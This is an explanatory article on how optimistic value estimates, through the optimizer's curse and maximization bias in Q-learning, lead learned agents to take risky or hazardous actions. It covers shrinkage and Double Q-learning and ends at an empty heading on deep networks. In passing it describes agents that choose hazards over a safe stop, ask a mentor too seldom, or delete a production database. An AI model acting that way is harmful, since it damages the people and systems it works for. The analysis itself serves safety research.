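# How optimistic value estimates turn into risk-seeking behavior in learned agents

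## Why the option that looks best tends to disappoint

Many artificial agents estimate how much each available option is worth and take the one with the highest estimate. Those estimates contain errors, and choosing the highest favors options the agent has overestimated, so on average it gets less than it predicted. Under some conditions, the errors also lead the agent to choose a riskier option over a safer one that is at least as good on average. Such a preference is risk-seeking behavior, whatever its cause, and it is most damaging near a hazard, meaning a state from which large or irreversible harm is likely.

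Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. In the basic loop, as Murphy (2024) sets it out in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent keeps an internal state, a rule known as the policy turns that state into an action, and the environment sends back an observation, which the agent uses to update its state. A reward is a number that scores a single action in a single state. The agent's goal is the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. For an agent that starts in state s₀ and follows policy π, that sum is the value of s₀:

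V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here R is the reward function, aₜ is the action at step t, and E is the average over everything that might happen along the way. A delivery robot that cuts across a wet ramp earns a small immediate reward by saving time, but the value of the move also depends on the deliveries it will miss if it slips. An effective agent has to choose actions by their value, which is why, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), so many algorithms center on estimating values accurately.

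The agent almost never knows the true values, so it relies on value estimates, which are predictions of the total future reward that follows from a state or an action. A Q-value is the estimate for taking a particular action in a particular state and following the policy afterwards. Many designs use an actor, which selects the actions, and a critic, a learned function that supplies the value estimates. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes this division as the basis of many deep reinforcement-learning algorithms. The inflation of the selected option is its estimated value minus its true value. If the critic estimates the selected action's value at 12 and its true value is 9, the inflation is 3.

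### Three options worth nothing

Inflation can occur without a faulty critic. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that it appears even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that each would average out to the true value over many repetitions. In the paper's example, an analyst chooses among three options, each worth exactly 0. The analyst measures each option once, with independent, normally distributed noise of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and picks the one with the highest reading. That reading averages 0.85, all of which is inflation because every option is worth 0.

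Each reading is as likely to fall below 0 as above it, but the highest of three falls below 0 only when all three do, which happens one time in eight. So seven times in eight, selecting the highest reading leads the analyst to predict a gain that does not exist, even though the individual measurements are not biased.

The inflation is proportional to the noise. If the noise doubles, every reading, including the highest, lands twice as far from the truth. With three equally good options, the inflation is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the noise. The inflation also grows with the number of options, because each extra reading is another chance of a large upward error. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives this from the distribution of the maximum. If one reading stays below some level with probability F, all N readings stay below it with probability F to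 the power N, which shrinks as N grows. A single reading is more than one standard deviation above the true value about 16% of the time, the highest of three about 40% of the time, and the highest of sixteen about 94% of the time.

| Number of equally good options | Average of the highest estimate, in standard deviations of noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
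| 16 | 1.77 |
| 30 | 2.04 |

The average overestimate grows slowly with the number of options, N. Going from four options to sixteen adds about 0.74 standard deviations, and the average can never exceed √(2 ln N) standard deviations. But it grows without limit as options are added, and software can generate candidates far more easily than a team of consultants can. If an engineer tries sixteen prompts for a language model on one small test and reports the best score, that score tends to overstate how well the prompt works for the same reason.

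Equal true values make the example clean, but the result does not depend on them, nor on the bell curve. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value, let s be the option the agent selects, and let b be the option that is truly best. Then

V_s − μ_s ≥ V_s − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first step holds because no option is truly worth more than b, and the second because the agent selected s for having the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages 0 because b is fixed in advance and its estimate is unbiased. The left-hand side is the inflation, so the average inflation cannot be negative. It is positive whenever there is any real chance that a worse option gets the highest estimate.

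The idea predates its name. In 1984, Harrison and March wrote of "postdecision surprise", the gap between a decision's actual result and the result predicted by the analysis. Auction theorists knew a closely related effect as the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces that idea to three oil-company engineers writing about drilling leases in 1971, and describes an experiment in which business students bid for jars each worth $8. The students' guesses of the value averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01.

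### When the true values differ

Three identical options are close to a worst case, since even a perfect measurement could not tell them apart. Smith and Winkler therefore also tested options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, keeping the noise at 1. As the separation Δ grows, the best option is chosen more often and the inflation falls. The 2006 paper got the direction of this effect right, but a mistake in the simulation model made its size wrong. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out the mistake, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, gave new figures, some of which are shown below.

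| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment as published | Corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Smith and Winkler call the average inflation "expected disappointment." At a separation of 1.0, where neighboring options differ by as much as the typical error, the curse loses just over a third of its strength. The original published column put the loss at about three quarters. Ben-Haim's notes still reprint that column, though they are dated almost thirteen years after the correction.

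An agent that picks the best option 73% of the time can still overestimate its pick by more than half a standard deviation. Part of this error comes from the other 27% of cases, when an inferior option's estimate is high enough to beat the best option's. But the correct picks are overestimated too. The best option tends to lose when its own estimate is low, so its estimates are higher on average when it wins than they are overall.

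Inflation also differs from the loss due to choosing badly. An agent can greatly overestimate what it will get and still choose as well as possible. At a separation of 0, inflation is at its largest, 0.85, but the agent loses nothing by its choice because all the options are equally good. At a separation of 1.0, inflation is 0.54, and the agent loses about 0.32 on average because it sometimes misses the best option.

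All these figures assume that the errors are independent, but often they are not. Estimates for several ways of developing one oil field, for example, may share a single guess about how much oil is there. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. With independent errors, at least one estimate is high 75% of the time, and the average inflation is 0.5. If the errors always agree, both estimates are high half the time and low half the time, and the average inflation is 0. If they always disagree, one estimate is high every time, and the inflation is 1. Selection is distorted by errors that differ between options, while a shared error moves all the estimates together and gives no option an undeserved lead. A critic that overestimates everything therefore does less harm to the ranking than its raw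 error would suggest.

### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as the noisy reading it is and combine it with what the agent knew beforehand, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Suppose that the true values of the options an agent meets vary around an average m with standard deviation τ, and that each reading V adds an independent error with standard deviation σ, both normally distributed. A candidate true value μ then has to answer to two things. It should not lie too far from the reading, at a penalty of (V − μ)²/σ², nor too far from the prior average, at a penalty of (μ − m)²/τ². Bayes' rule multiplies the two bell curves, which amounts to adding the penalties, and the total is smallest where

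(V − μ)/σ² = (μ − m)/τ²

Solving for μ gives the adjusted estimate:

adjusted estimate = m + α(V − m), where α = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

This adjustment is called shrinkage. The factor α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the reading's distance from the average that the agent should keep. When the readings are precise and the options differ widely, α is near 1 and the estimate hardly changes. It falls toward 0 as the readings get noisier or the options more similar. In the three-option example the true values do not vary, so τ and α are both 0 and every estimate becomes 0, which is the correct value.

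For a less extreme case, let the prior average be 0 and both standard deviations be 1, so that α is one half. Readings of 1.8, 0.6 and −0.4 then become 0.9, 0.3 and −0.2. Because the readings now vary with both the true values and the noise, their standard deviation is about 1.41, and the highest of three averages 1.20 over many such choices. The option with the highest reading is worth 0.60 on average, so halving the reading removes exactly the average inflation.

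That exactness does not depend on the numbers in the example. An unbiased reading is right on average for a given true value, but an agent choosing among options knows only the readings. The adjusted estimate is right on average for a given set of readings. The choice depends only on those readings, so choosing the highest adjusted estimate introduces no further error. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that works through the proof, warns that this holds only if the agent's prior matches the distribution that produces the options. Suppose the agent in the example believes that true values have a standard deviation of 2 when the real figure is 1. It computes an α of 0.8 and predicts 0.96 for an option worth 0.60, so well over half of the inflation remains. If it believes the standard deviation is 0.5, it predicts 0.24, which is too low by the same amount.

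Ben-Haim raises the practical objection that someone has to supply these distributions. Smith and Winkler partly answer it by letting the estimates inform the prior, shrinking towards a blend of a general prior average and the average of the estimates at hand. An agent can also do without a prior by selecting an option with one set of estimates and then valuing it with a second, independent set. The errors in the second set had no part in the selection, so they average out to zero. However, the agent has less data for making the selection because it must reserve some measurements for the second set.

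### A better number and the same choice

Shrinkage has a limit that is easy to miss. If all the options share one prior and one level of noise, they share one α, and for any two options i and j

adjusted estimate of i − adjusted estimate of j = α(V_i − V_j)

When α is above 0, the difference keeps its sign, so the options stay in the same order. The agent chooses the same option as before and gets the same true value from it. In the example above, the option estimated at 1.8 still wins after the adjustment, but its predicted value is now 0.9. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he says that the problem is an over-optimistic estimate of the net value and that the optimizer isn't necessarily making bad decisions.

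A more accurate estimate can still be useful, because other calculations may use it. Gelman gives the example of a decision tree in which chance first determines the situation and the decision maker then picks the better-looking of two options. Averaging over the situations does not cancel the inflation, because each pick adds its own upward error to the total, so the tree looks more valuable than it is. Learning rules that build one value estimate from the highest of several others have a version of this problem, known as maximization bias.

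The best correction therefore depends on how the estimate will be used. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, separates the error in valuing a selected winner from the regret of having selected the wrong one, and finds that the optimal correction changes with the objective. A method that removes the bias from an agent's predictions may not change its behavior. Shrinkage can change the choice only if the options differ in α or in their prior averages, as when the agent has measured one option many times and another only once.

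## When an inflated estimate changes the choice

An inflated value estimate becomes a safety problem when it leads an agent to choose a dangerous option over a safe one. But an agent can also take bad risks when its estimates are accurate. Its objective may reward variability in returns, or its designers may have added a bonus to make it explore. Better estimates would not fix either problem.

### Three causes of risk-seeking behavior

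An objective rewards spread when a variable result scores higher than a steady one with the same average. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) studies an objective called ReMax, which scores a policy by the best of several tries. In one example, the agent has two tries and two options. One option is worth 2 for certain. The other is worth 10 with probability one in ten and otherwise nothing, so it averages 1. An agent that maximizes average reward never picks the gamble. Under ReMax, however, trying each option once gives a best result of 2.8 on average, because the agent keeps the sure 2 and adds a small chance of 10. If the agent has to use the same probabilities for both tries, its best policy picks the gamble about 31% of the time. With a single try, that policy averages 1.69 instead of 2, even though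 the agent has made no error about either option. Nishimori and colleagues point out that exploring is pointless for an agent that gets no second try, and an agent near a hazard may not get one.

Limited resources can have a similar effect. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) assumes agents that optimize perfectly while trying to survive, and identifies when they become risk-neutral, risk-seeking or focused on survival. Risk-seeking could arise because an agent with one unit of budget left can lose only that unit, so a gamble's larger potential losses are no worse for it than losing that unit.

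Exploration bonuses make an agent take chances to help it learn. *On Optimistic versus Randomized Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the optimistic version, in which the agent replaces each value estimate with the highest statistically plausible value given its data. An action it has tried three times then gets a larger bonus than one it has tried three thousand times. According to *DROP* (2024), optimism helps an agent gather diverse experience "without fear of the unknown states". This is useful in a video game, but much less useful when the agent is near a ledge it could fall from.

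Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that if an agent is guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any computable environment, then any event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes permanently out of reach. This is because such an agent has to keep trying everything. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, since a real-world agent that has no way to destroy itself has probably lost most of its power to act. The proof assumes that the environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. The guarantee doesn't protect the agent, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation, and even the best policy does badly once the agent is in a trap.

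Estimation error can make an agent seek risk even when it has no exploration bonus and its objective doesn't favor risk. If a delivery robot keeps crossing a wet ramp, an observer cannot tell from the crossings alone whether its objective favors risk, its designers gave it a bonus for exploring, or it overestimates the value of crossing. More data about the ramp would help separate these explanations, because it should shrink an estimation error or a well-designed bonus but would not change what the objective rewards.

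### Estimation uncertainty and outcome randomness

Suppose the robot knows that crossing the ramp gives a reward of 10 half the time and −12 the other half. This spread is outcome randomness, which more data would not reduce. The average reward is −1, so a risk-neutral agent that can stay put for 0 refuses to cross. Now suppose that crossing always gives −1, but the robot has only one rough measurement of that reward. All the doubt is now estimation uncertainty. A risk-neutral agent can cross by mistake only in this second case.

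Randomness in outcomes still matters because it makes estimates noisy. If single results have a standard deviation of 4, the average of 16 tries has a standard deviation of 1, and halving that takes 64 tries in total. An agent with few tries therefore has poor estimates where results vary widely.

An exploration bonus can also reward randomness in an action's outcomes as if it were uncertainty about the action's value. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) considers adding a bonus based on the spread of returns that a distributional critic predicts, which mixes the two. The randomness never goes away, so the agent keeps favoring high-variance actions long after it has learned what they are worth. To counter this, the paper shrinks the bonus on a schedule.

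In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) dispute the two-way split, arguing that machine-learning papers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities. They would start from the decision, measuring uncertainty by the loss an agent expects from its best available action, and then ask how much of that loss new data would remove.

Whether more data helps depends on where it comes from, which is a serious complication for hazards. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example with two regions. All the training data comes from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In the other region, every label equals the same hidden bit. No amount of data from the first region helps predict the hidden bit, but a single observation from the second reveals it. Similarly, an agent that stays away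 from a ledge won't learn what happens at the edge by taking a million more steps on flat ground. Young also proves that a common measure of estimation uncertainty, the disagreement among separately trained networks, can fall to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same. A correction that relies on this disagreement could then miss the hazard altogether.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, varied an agent's attitude to estimation uncertainty directly. Their agent considers many possible versions of its environment. If version j has probability p_j, and a plan's average return in that version is R_j, the agent scores the plan by

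score = (1/β) log Σ p_j exp(β R_j)

For small β, this score is roughly the average of the R_j plus β/2 times their variance. A positive β therefore raises the score when the agent is uncertain about the environment, and a negative β lowers it. Suppose an agent believes a ramp is equally likely to be worth 8 or −10. A risk-neutral agent values the ramp at −1. With β at 0.05 the score is 0.96, and with β at −0.05 it is −2.96. The agent's beliefs are the same in all three cases, but only the agent with positive β prefers the ramp to a safe option worth 0.

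In the experiment, the agent crossed a grid to reach a goal. Stepping into water carried a penalty of 10 and ended the episode, and every ordinary step carried a penalty of 0.1. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis added a second, almost identical grid with the goal in a different place, so that the agent always faced some uncertainty. Over about 100 runs, regret, meaning the shortfall from the best risk-neutral policy, rose as the agents became more risk-taking. The risk-neutral and risk-averse agents behaved almost identically, with only a minor difference in falls into the water.

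So in this grid, a preference for uncertainty was enough to worsen performance, while an aversion to it added very little safety. Regret is an imperfect measure of danger, though, because it counts wasted steps as well as falls. The experiment also changed the agent's preferences, not its estimates, so it does not show that estimation error has the same effect. In a second test, on when to buy a financial option, β did not control the agent's caution reliably. The mildest risk-averse setting made the agent overly cautious, while two stronger ones made it behave much like an ordinary agent.

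### One safe exit and many hazards

To isolate estimation error, give a neutral agent a safe option that it knows is worth 0 and k hazardous options that are each truly worth −1. It measures every hazardous option once, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, and takes whatever looks best. A hazardous option looks better than safety when its error exceeds 1. Writing Φ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given level, one option stays below 0 with probability Φ(1/σ), and all k of them do with probability Φ(1/σ)^k. The agent therefore makes an unsafe choice with probability

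1 − Φ(1/σ)^k

| Hazardous options | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16% | 31% |
| 3 | 7% | 40% | 67% |
| 10 | 21% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

When σ is 1, the agent usually stays safe if there is one hazard but usually chooses a hazard if there are ten, even though each is measured just as well. With ten hazards, halving the noise lowers the probability of choosing one from 82% to 21%. At that lower noise level, the probability rises to 90% if the agent can think up a hundred hazardous actions.

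The errors heavily favor acting. If the ten options were each truly worth +1, the agent would wrongly stay put only if all ten readings fell below 0, which at σ = 1 happens about once in a hundred million times. Noise can make an agent too cautious about a single option, but when it picks the highest of many estimates, a few overestimates are enough to make it act, and the underestimates mostly don't affect its choice.

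Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, tested learning agents on a small task with this structure. The agent can go right and finish with 0, or go left to a place with eight actions, whose rewards vary by up to 1 either side of a common average. When that average was −0.1, Double Q-learning, a method that tends to underestimate, found the best policy soonest. When it was +0.1, ordinary Q-learning, which tends to overestimate, was fastest, and Double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. Overestimation drew the agent towards the noisy region either way, and whether that helped depended on what was there. (Roulette, on which Q-learning has also had a well-known test, offers many losing bets against walking away with nothing.)

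All the methods eventually learned to avoid the bad region, but only after the agent had entered it and received bad rewards. The worst of these was −1.1, and the agent could always start again, which it cannot do in the table's calculation.

### Ranking errors and act-or-stop errors

An agent makes a ranking error when it prefers the worse of two uncertain options. It makes an act-or-stop error when it takes an uncertain option even though a known alternative, such as stopping or asking a person, would have been better. Overestimating all the uncertain options by the same amount cannot cause a ranking error, but it can easily cause an act-or-stop error.

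If the critic overestimates all ten hazards by a further 0.5, with σ still at 0.5, their ranking does not change. But the value of stopping is known and does not rise with the others, so the chance of an unsafe choice increases from 21% to 82%, the same increase that doubling the noise would cause. If the shared overestimate were larger than 1, the agent would act every time even without noise. A test that checks only whether a critic ranks actions correctly would not detect the shared overestimate.

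Shrinkage can help here even when it leaves the order of the uncertain options unchanged. The agent knows the safe value s exactly, so it shrinks only the uncertain readings. In the earlier notation, with m the prior average and τ the spread of the true values, the adjusted estimate beats s only if

V > s + (s − m) σ²/τ²

The last term is a safety margin. With s at 0, m at −1 and both standard deviations at 1, a reading has to exceed 1 instead of 0. An option truly worth −1 then passes about 2% of the time, down from 16%. With ten such options, the chance of an unsafe choice falls from 82% to 21%.

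However, the margin depends on the prior. If the agent expects uncertain options to be as good as the safe one on average (m equals s), the margin is zero and shrinkage doesn't change whether the agent acts. If it expects them to be better, the margin is negative. An agent whose prior comes from mostly harmless situations would then be more willing to act near a hazard after the correction than before it.

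Unequal noise can cause ranking errors as well. If one path is truly better than another by 1 and both estimates have noise of 0.5, the agent picks the worse path about 8% of the time. If the noise on the worse path rises to 2, the error rate rises to about 31%. The error rate cannot pass 50% with only two options, but it can when many noisy options compete with one that the agent has measured well.

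In this example, shrinkage reverses the ranking of two paths. Suppose the prior average is 0 and τ is 1 for both. A familiar path has a reading of 1.2 with noise of 1, and a path along a ledge has a reading of 4 with noise of 3. The agent should keep half of the first reading and a tenth of the second, which gives estimates of 0.6 and 0.4. It would then choose the familiar path, whereas it would have chosen the ledge based on the raw readings.

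Economists face a choice between acting and doing nothing when they set policy from noisy estimates. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) studies the common practice of treating an estimated effect as exact and choosing the action that would then hit the target. In the simplest case, policymakers divide the target by the estimated effect. If the target is 1, the true effect is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.1, they set the instrument to 10, get a result of 5 and miss by 4. Doing nothing would have missed by 1. If the standard error is 0.5, a rule that accounts for the uncertainty in the estimate sets the instrument to about 0.38 and misses by 0.81.

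The problem in this example comes from an effect estimated too low, so it is only analogous to inflation, but the results still bear on how an agent should treat its estimates. When there are several targets, doing nothing gives the best worst-case guarantee but makes no use of the data. Montiel Olea and colleagues prefer the dampened rule, whose worst case with a single instrument they put at no more than 10.4% above that minimum. They also advise policymakers to use noisy but unbiased estimates in the rule rather than precise ones with a moderate bias. The rule can account for noise of a known size but not for unmeasured bias.

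### A disaster missing from the data

Assuming bell-shaped noise understates how badly an agent can misjudge a hazard. Suppose an option yields a reward of 1 on 99% of tries and a loss of 1,000 on the other 1%. Its true average is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01. An agent that tries it 30 times has a 0.99³⁰, or 74%, chance of seeing no loss. It would then estimate the average as exactly 1 and, because all 30 results are the same, see no sign of noise.

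The estimate is unbiased even here. In the other 26% of cases, the agent sees at least one loss and its average drops to about −32 or lower, which balances the many small overestimates. But a neutral agent comparing this option with a safe 0 makes the wrong choice 74% of the time, even with only one hazardous option. With two such options, at least one looks harmless 93% of the time. The agent would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss, and it would incur any loss it saw.

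A correction based on the observed spread does nothing, because the observed outcomes are all the same. A prior that allows for the loss does much better. If the agent knows that a loss of 1,000 is possible and starts by treating every loss rate as equally likely, then after 30 clean tries it estimates the rate at 1 in 32 and the option's value at about −30. It would need about a thousand clean tries before accepting the option. The estimate is too pessimistic for this option, but it leads to the right choice. This approach only works if someone has thought of the disaster beforehand.

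People who learn from experience make similar mistakes. *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* puts the usual sample at 5 to 10 draws per option, and someone who draws 10 times would miss a one-in-100 loss 90% of the time. Small samples only partly explain these mistakes, since they persist when experimenters remove the sampling error. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that people chose as if rare events happened less often than they did, though less so when the rare event was also extreme. People choose differently when they read the odds instead of learning them from experience, which *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) calls the description-experience gap.

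Testers of language-model agents have the same difficulty. A single run that deletes a production database can outweigh thousands of good runs, but ordinary sampling seldom finds such a run. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) alters the model to fail more often, samples from the altered version, and reweights the results to estimate how often the original fails. Testers can therefore look for such failures outside live use.

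An agent can also ask for help when it is unsure whether an action is safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that most formal guarantees for learning algorithms assume that every mistake is recoverable. In their model, the agent never observes how dangerous an action was and learns only by asking a mentor. They prove that, in general, an algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But they also give an algorithm that does nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, provided that the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and that advice about one situation carries over to similar ones. An agent that compares value estimates, however, treats asking as one more option, whose value it roughly knows, so it will ask too seldom if it overestimates the other options.

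### Conditions for an unsafe choice

If estimation error is what drives an agent towards hazards, unsafe choices should depend on four conditions:

- **Noisier estimates near the hazard.** Unsafe choices should become more common as these estimates get noisier, even if the true values stay the same. Corrections that grow with the noise should reduce them.
- **Many options.** Unsafe choices should increase with the number of hazardous options the agent compares, and increase less when the errors are shared.
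- **A safe alternative of known value.** An overestimate shared by all the uncertain options should make the agent stop or ask less often, even when it ranks those options correctly.
- **Commitment before feedback.** Unsafe choices should persist where the agent must commit before it sees the consequences. Where it can fail cheaply and try again they should fade, and feedback may even leave it too cautious, because an agent that abandons an option after early bad luck never finds out that it was good.

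## How Q-learning creates and spreads overestimates

In most of the examples so far, an agent estimated some values and picked the highest, and the error affected only that choice. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, also uses the highest estimate for the next state each time it updates a value. An overestimate in one state therefore enters the estimates for the states that lead to it, and can affect choices the agent makes many steps before reaching a hazard.

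### The maximum in the update

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then changes its Q-value by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, a fresh estimate of what the action is worth. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting the old estimate gives the gap between the two, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap the agent closes.

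The reward in the target is observed, but the maximum comes from the agent's own estimates. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. Suppose a delivery robot values stepping onto a ramp at 4. The step gives a reward of −1, and the three actions available on the ramp have estimates of 6, 4 and 2, although each is really worth 4. With γ at 0.95, the target is −1 + 0.95 × 6 = 4.7, and with α at 0.1 the robot raises its estimate to 4.07. The correct target was 2.8, which would have lowered the estimate to 3.88. The update went in the wrong direction even though the three estimates on the ramp were right on average.

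A small learning rate smooths out luck in individual rewards. It cannot remove this error, because the target is too high on average:

E[ max Q(s′, a′) ] ≥ max E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

The average of the maximum estimate is at least the maximum of the average estimates. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which says that for a convex function, such as the maximum, the average of the outputs is at least the output at the average input. Suppose one training run gives two actions estimates of 3 and 0, and another, equally likely, gives them 0 and 2. Taking the maximum in each run gives 3 and 2, which average 2.5. Averaging the runs first gives 1.5 and 1, whose maximum is 1.5. The first result is larger because the maximum can pick a different action in each run, whereas averaging first means picking one action for both. When the estimates are unbiased, the maximum of the averages is the true value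 of the best next action, and the average of the maximum exceeds it unless the same truly best action has the highest estimate every time. This excess is called maximization bias, and it is the optimizer's curse occurring within a learning rule.

Thrun and Schwartz worked out its size in 1993 for m actions whose errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and +ε. The bias in the target is then at most

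γε (m − 1)/(m + 1)

The bias is largest when all the actions in a state are equally good. The m errors then divide the interval from −ε to ε into m + 1 gaps that are equally long on average. The largest error is one gap below ε, so it averages ε − 2ε/(m + 1) = ε(m − 1)/(m + 1), which is then multiplied by the discount factor γ. With ten actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.95, the bias is 0.95 × 9/11, or about 0.78 per update.

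This bias can never exceed γε when the errors are uniformly distributed, because such errors have a maximum size, but normally distributed errors have no maximum. *QSIM* (2026) applies the earlier bound of √(2 ln N) standard deviations to teams of learning agents, where N is the number of joint actions the team could take. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, which gives a bound of 4.8 times the standard deviation of the noise.

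Overestimates can occur even when the environment is not random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) proved a lower bound on the overestimate that holds whatever the source of the errors, even if they are not independent. If all m actions in a state are equally good, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero but have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With ten actions and C = 1, this minimum is one third, which occurs when nine estimates are each one third too high and the tenth is 3 too low.

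"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" also describes an experiment that fitted curves to exact, noise-free values at a few states, with ten equally good actions in each. The highest of the ten fitted curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. Curves flexible enough to pass through every sampled point produced larger overestimates, because they strayed further from the true value between the points. An agent with a large neural network and little data near a hazard is in a similar position.

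### How the error travels backwards

Suppose a junction has ten actions, each worth 0, and the errors in their estimates are spread evenly between −1 and +1. The highest estimate averages 0.82. With a discount factor of 0.95, the estimate for an action that leads to the junction averages 0.78, and the estimate for an action one step earlier averages 0.74. Ten steps away, the estimate is still 0.49 too high on average, even if no other estimate along the route has an error of its own. A robot there would on average choose the route to the junction over one correctly estimated at 0.4.

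If every state has such errors, each update adds its own bias to the bias already in the next state's estimate. The total bias B satisfies B = 0.78 + 0.95B, so it can reach about 15.5, twenty times the bias from a single update. That figure is a limit for long tasks in which no action is ever clearly better than the others. In practice, states differ in how many actions they offer and how noisy their estimates are, and these differences matter more than the total bias. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that bootstrapping uneven errors spreads wrong information about which states are better than others.

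Underestimates spread less easily than overestimates because the maximum usually selects another action when one action's estimate is too low. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derives separate upper bounds for the two kinds of error. The bound for negative errors is sharper, while the maximum can amplify positive errors. Lee notes that the difference is between two upper bounds, so it need not appear in any particular run.

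### 170 losing bets

Van Hasselt tested Q-learning on roulette in *Double Q-learning*, the 2010 paper that named the best-known remedy for overestimation. The player can choose among 170 bets of $1 each or walk away, which is worth exactly $0. Nearly every bet returns 94.7 cents on average, a loss of about 5 cents, and one returns slightly less. After each bet, the player faces the same choices again. The discount factor was 0.95, and each trial updated all 171 actions once.

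After 100,000 trials with a learning rate of 1/n, where n is the number of updates so far, Q-learning valued every bet between $22.63 and $22.67. With a rate of 1/n^0.8, it valued them between $9.58 and $9.64. The true value of betting once and then leaving is about −$0.05.

The early trials explain much of this. Both schedules start with a learning rate of 1, so the first update sets each estimate to the result of a single spin, and a winning bet on one number shows a profit of $35. The maximum then feeds that profit into the targets of all 170 bets. Later spins correct the estimate of each bet's average reward, but the shared future value in the target declines only as fast as the agent forgets it. By a rough calculation, even if no new overestimates entered, halving the $22.65 at a rate of 1/n would take more than 400,000 times as many trials, and halving the $9.60 at 1/n^0.8 would take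 about three times as many.

With either schedule, the estimated values of the bets ended up within 6 cents of one another, so almost all of the error was shared. The shared error has little effect on which bet looks best, but it makes betting look better than walking away, which leads to no further state and so keeps its value of 0. This is an act-or-stop error, and a player who followed the estimates would never stop betting. The experiment measured only the bias, since it updated every action regardless of what a player would have chosen.

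This optimism remained even after every bet had been tried 100,000 times, whereas a well-designed exploration bonus would have faded. Van Hasselt and colleagues later called such errors "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty".

### Selecting with one table, valuing with another

Double Q-learning builds the earlier remedy, selecting with one set of estimates and valuing with another, into the update. It keeps two tables of Q-values, A and B, and learns as follows:

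1. The agent chooses an action using both tables, for instance by averaging them, and observes the reward and the next state.
2. It picks one table at random to update. Suppose it picks A.
3. It finds the action a* that has the highest estimate in table A for the next state.
4. It looks up a* in table B, and moves A's estimate towards r + γQ_B(s′, a*).

When the agent picks B to update, the tables swap roles. Each experience updates only one table, so the tables' errors stay largely separate. In the roulette test, Double Q-learning approached the right values much sooner than Q-learning, with no significant underestimation.

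Double Q-learning can underestimate the value of the best action in other problems. Let p_j be the probability that table A selects action j, whose true value is μ_j. If B is unbiased and independent of A, B's estimate of the selected action averages Σ p_j μ_j. This weighted average of the true values cannot exceed the largest of them, and equals it only if A always selects one of the best actions. With two actions worth 1 and 0, and noise of standard deviation 1 in every estimate, A selects the better one 76% of the time. The double estimate therefore averages 0.76, which is 0.24 below the best action's true value, whereas the ordinary maximum averages 1.20. In roulette this shortfall is tiny, because the best and the typical action differ by only 5 cents.

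On average, the double estimate still equals the true value of the action that A selected, so its inflation is zero. It is too low only as an estimate of the best action's value.

Van Hasselt also tested both algorithms on a small grid where every step gave +10 or −12 with equal probability and the goal gave +5. The shortest route takes five actions and averages +0.2 per step. Double Q-learning earned much more reward than Q-learning over 10,000 steps, but its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly closer to the true value of 0.36. The average size of the error at one state is therefore a poor guide to whether errors change the agent's choices.

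### Deep networks and Atari games

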